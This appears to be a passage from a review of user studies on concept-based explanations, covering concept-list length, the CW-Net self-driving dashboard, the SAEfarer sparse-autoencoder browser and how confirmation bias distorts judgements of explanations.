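People would score 25 per cent by guessing. Anyone who marked every concept correctly would score 100 per cent, because the researchers used only pictures for which the correct marks lead to the classifier's answer. So more than a third of the predictions were wrong because people missed objects or saw ones that weren't there.

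For the three groups with concepts, the last column treats the scene that got the most points from a participant's marks as their answer, even if they would have named a different one. It therefore measures whether people can supply a formula with the right inputs, which they could do without understanding the classifier. The advantage over example pictures is also too small to rely on. Scores had standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, and each group had only about 31 members if the groups were of similar size, so a difference of five points could easily be chance.

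Participants then saw how often explanations of each length matched the classifier, and chose the length they preferred. Of the participants, 28 per cent preferred 8 concepts, 33 per cent preferred 16, 21 per cent preferred 32 and only 6 per cent preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues took 32 as the upper limit, far below the 112 concepts of the bird models or the 1,197 of Network Dissection.

That limit reflects people's preferences more than their abilities. Nobody did the recognition task with 64 concepts, and nothing in the table changes abruptly at 32. Recognition had already dropped by almost 11 points between 8 and 16 concepts. A list of 32 took nearly three times as long as a list of 8 and produced no better predictions, so eight concepts were enough for this task.

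A different task might give a different number. Having to mark every concept makes long lists slow, but an ordinary reader could check the few concepts with the largest weights and stop. A reader who overlooks the cushion loses 0.4 points, compared with 4.2 for the bed.

### Concepts on a dashboard

A driver can't work through a checklist in traffic. Kenny and colleagues' wrapper, CW-Net, makes a driving planner choose its path from concept scores. They displayed the scores on a dashboard in a test car owned by Motional, a robotaxi developer, with an experienced safety driver behind the wheel. They published the final version of the study in *Nature* in September 2026.

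Tomov (2026), one of the study's senior authors, describes two of the events in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the team removed it. The dashboard pointed to "approaching stopped vehicle", though there was none, and Tomov attributes the mistake to the planner's training data.

The car also stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the driver became more careful after noticing that the score for "close to cyclist" was low. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that a separate emergency system had applied the brakes. The sensors had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists.

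This second event shows the dashboard's value more clearly, since the driver had no other sign that anything was wrong. It also contradicts the part of Tomov's account in which a concept triggers the braking, because no concept triggered this stop. The scores come from the planner, which other systems in the car can override. A driver who took the dashboard as an explanation of the whole car could have concluded that the concept detector was faulty and the planner was fine.

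Two anecdotes can't show how much the display helps in general, so Kenny and colleagues also ran online studies. In the 2024 version, 120 people rated their agreement with the driver's mistaken belief from 1 to 7. The average was 3.37 with the explanations and 5.46 without them. The difference is large, but people can abandon a wrong belief without acquiring the right one, and participants didn't have to make any predictions.

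The published version tested whether concepts help people predict what a self-driving car will do. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes two online studies, one with nine experts from Motional and 30 other people, and another with 99 people who passed attention checks. The concepts significantly improved people's predictions, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. In the larger study, the improvement extended to surprising events. Neither account gives the size of the improvement, and a small one would hardly justify another display in a car.

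The larger study sensibly compared the concepts with information about speed and steering, since almost any extra information about a car might help people guess its next move. Its recordings are a weaker point, because a person was driving and the participants were not watching the planner control the car.

The result is still encouraging compared with the earlier user study of a pedestrian classifier, where predictions did not improve. But it comes from one type of planner and a limited set of situations, and nobody has shown that the display prevents crashes. The Rundown also reports that the concept scores contained errors and that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

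### Predicting without knowing the cause

A concept explanation can help people predict what a model will do even if it doesn't identify the right causes. In an invented example, a car brakes on 30 out of 100 approaches to a junction. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" is high on 28 of those 30 and on 4 of the other 70. A passenger who expects braking only when the score is high will be right 94 times. Without the score, the passenger's best simple strategy is never to expect braking, which is right 70 times.

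The passenger would do just as well if the score didn't affect the brakes and only rose and fell with something that did. To find out whether the score affects the brakes, an engineer has to set it low on the 28 approaches and see whether the car still brakes.

For a third event in the study, which involved the concept "close to vehicle", Kenny and colleagues used a variant of CW-Net that computed its concepts alongside the planner, so the concepts had no effect on the driving. The display could still help someone anticipate what the car would do, as a barometer helps people anticipate rain.

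In the main version, the scores determine the planner's choice. But Rountree and colleagues found that on other tasks this kind of wrapper spread the effect about evenly over all concepts, present or absent. When their simulated aircraft was climbing in lead pursuit, the absent concept "lag pursuit" accounted for 41 per cent of the effect on average and "lead pursuit" for 30.5 per cent, though the margins of error overlap. A pilot who saw "lead pursuit" on a display would have known which manoeuvre the aircraft was flying but might have been misled about what was moving the controls.

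Rountree and colleagues did not examine the planner in Motional's car, which used different concepts and had far more training data, so its scores may be more reliable. Until someone measures this, the studies with people support the claim that the display helps them predict, but not that it identifies the causes.

How much it matters to know the causes depends on the user. A safety driver mostly needs to know when to take over, and a reliable warning is useful whatever its cause. An engineer who wants to stop the car braking for vehicles that aren't there needs to know what to change. The driver also needs to know the causes when conditions differ from those in which the warning was reliable, for example after a software update.

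Other recent tests have the same gap or a larger one. Mayne and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models, rather than people, made predictions. The test in which four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves had no control group.

### Browsing thousands of features

A dashboard has room for a handful of concepts chosen in advance, but sparse autoencoders produce thousands of unnamed features, and a user has to find the interesting ones. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built a browser called SAEfarer to help with this search. They used it on a model that sorts news articles into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. The autoencoder had 6,144 features, of which eight could be active at once on any word or piece of a word.

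There are too many features (6,144) to read through, so the browser ranks them by their connection with the model's answers and mistakes. For example, if a feature is active somewhere in 50 articles, and the model labels ten of them "business" although they are about technology, the feature's score for that mistake is 20 per cent. A user who wants to know why the model confuses the two topics can start with the highest-scoring features. For each one, the browser shows excerpts on which the feature was active, the model's answers on those articles, and a box for trying out new text.

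The participants were five doctoral students who worked on interpretability and already knew about sparse autoencoders. After a tutorial and some practice, each had 30 minutes to explore the news model. The available features included one for sports statistics, which was closely tied to correct answers of "sport", and others for hostages and for Nintendo's game consoles.

The students ran into several problems. Some found features with high error rates, but the model's errors seemed reasonable from the excerpts. The browser showed only a few words around each activation, so the students could not tell whether the model was wrong or the article was mislabeled. Copying an excerpt into the test box could change the feature's response, because its activity also depended on the rest of the article. Most students wanted to see all the features active on one text, which the browser couldn't show.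 One student liked the tool but thought poor features would limit it.

Strong examples could also give users too narrow an idea of a feature. One feature responded most strongly to the space shuttle, and less strongly to *Star Trek*, a probe passing Venus, and the verb "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. A user who named it "space shuttle" from the top examples would often mispredict it, as people did with the image units that Zimmermann and colleagues studied. The ranking makes this worse because it counts a weak activation on a single word as much as a strong one.

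The students gave the browser an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good". Kerrigan and colleagues did not ask the students to predict the model's answers or count the faults they found, so the study can't show whether half an hour with the features improved anyone's understanding of the model. The study was a pilot, and its list of complaints will probably help the next designer more than the score.

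Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings show only correlation. A button that switches a feature off and reruns the classifier would let users check whether that feature contributes to a mistake.

### Explanations that confirm what people expect

Bjøru and colleagues point out, but don't test, that people may perceive an explanation as more understandable when it agrees with what they already expect. For example, most readers would call an explanation clearer if it said that a classifier recognises cornfields by "field" and "plant" rather than by "tyre" and "dog", because people recognise cornfields by the first two as well. They would make this judgement without any evidence about the classifier.

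The preference does more harm when it affects which explanations people see. In the "bedroom" example from Ramaswamy and colleagues, "sky" adds 1.3 points, more than any concept except "bed". A researcher who shortens the list for publication will be tempted to drop "sky" because it looks like a mistake. It may well be one, but it may also show that the classifier relies on the view from the window, which an explanation ought to reveal. Bjøru and colleagues therefore treat such selection as a source of bias, and add that a faithful explanation can mislead just as badly if the reader misinterprets it.

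The safety driver's first theory shows how hard it can be to give up an expectation, since every stop near the cone seemed to confirm it. The useful explanation involved a vehicle that wasn't there, but a dashboard reading "close to traffic cone" would have looked clear.

Asking people whether they understood will not catch this problem, and an ordinary prediction test may not either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model behaves as people expect in 80 cases out of 100. Explanation A merely confirms their expectations, so they get all 80 of those cases right and the other 20 wrong. Explanation B describes what the model really does, but it is harder to follow:

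| | 80 expected cases | 20 surprising cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 80 right | 0 right | 80% |
| Explanation B | 74 right | 12 right | 86% |

If the researchers test only typical cases, A scores 100 per cent against 92.5 per cent. They need to include enough surprising cases and report them separately. It also helps to have participants write down a prediction before they see the explanation, because the researchers can then count how often the explanation corrected a mistake and how often it introduced one.

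Kenny and colleagues chose driving situations in which the natural interpretation was wrong, and the 99-person driving study looked at surprising events. It would be useful to add a sham explanation, so that some participants see the real concept scores and others see scores from a different drive. In the 2024 study, people who saw the concepts agreed less with the driver's wrong belief, but a display that wrongly identified some other object as the cause might have made them doubt that belief too.

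The strictest test of whether people can find a model's errors uses faults that researchers have planted, so that the researchers know the right answer. Some participants should get a model without the fault, since otherwise anyone who suspects everything will score well. Kim and colleagues tested heat maps on captioned pictures in much the same way. Researchers could train a copy of the news classifier to label every article that mentions a certain city "business". Half the participants would search for the fault with the feature browser and half with a plain list of the model's mistakes, to test whether the features help.
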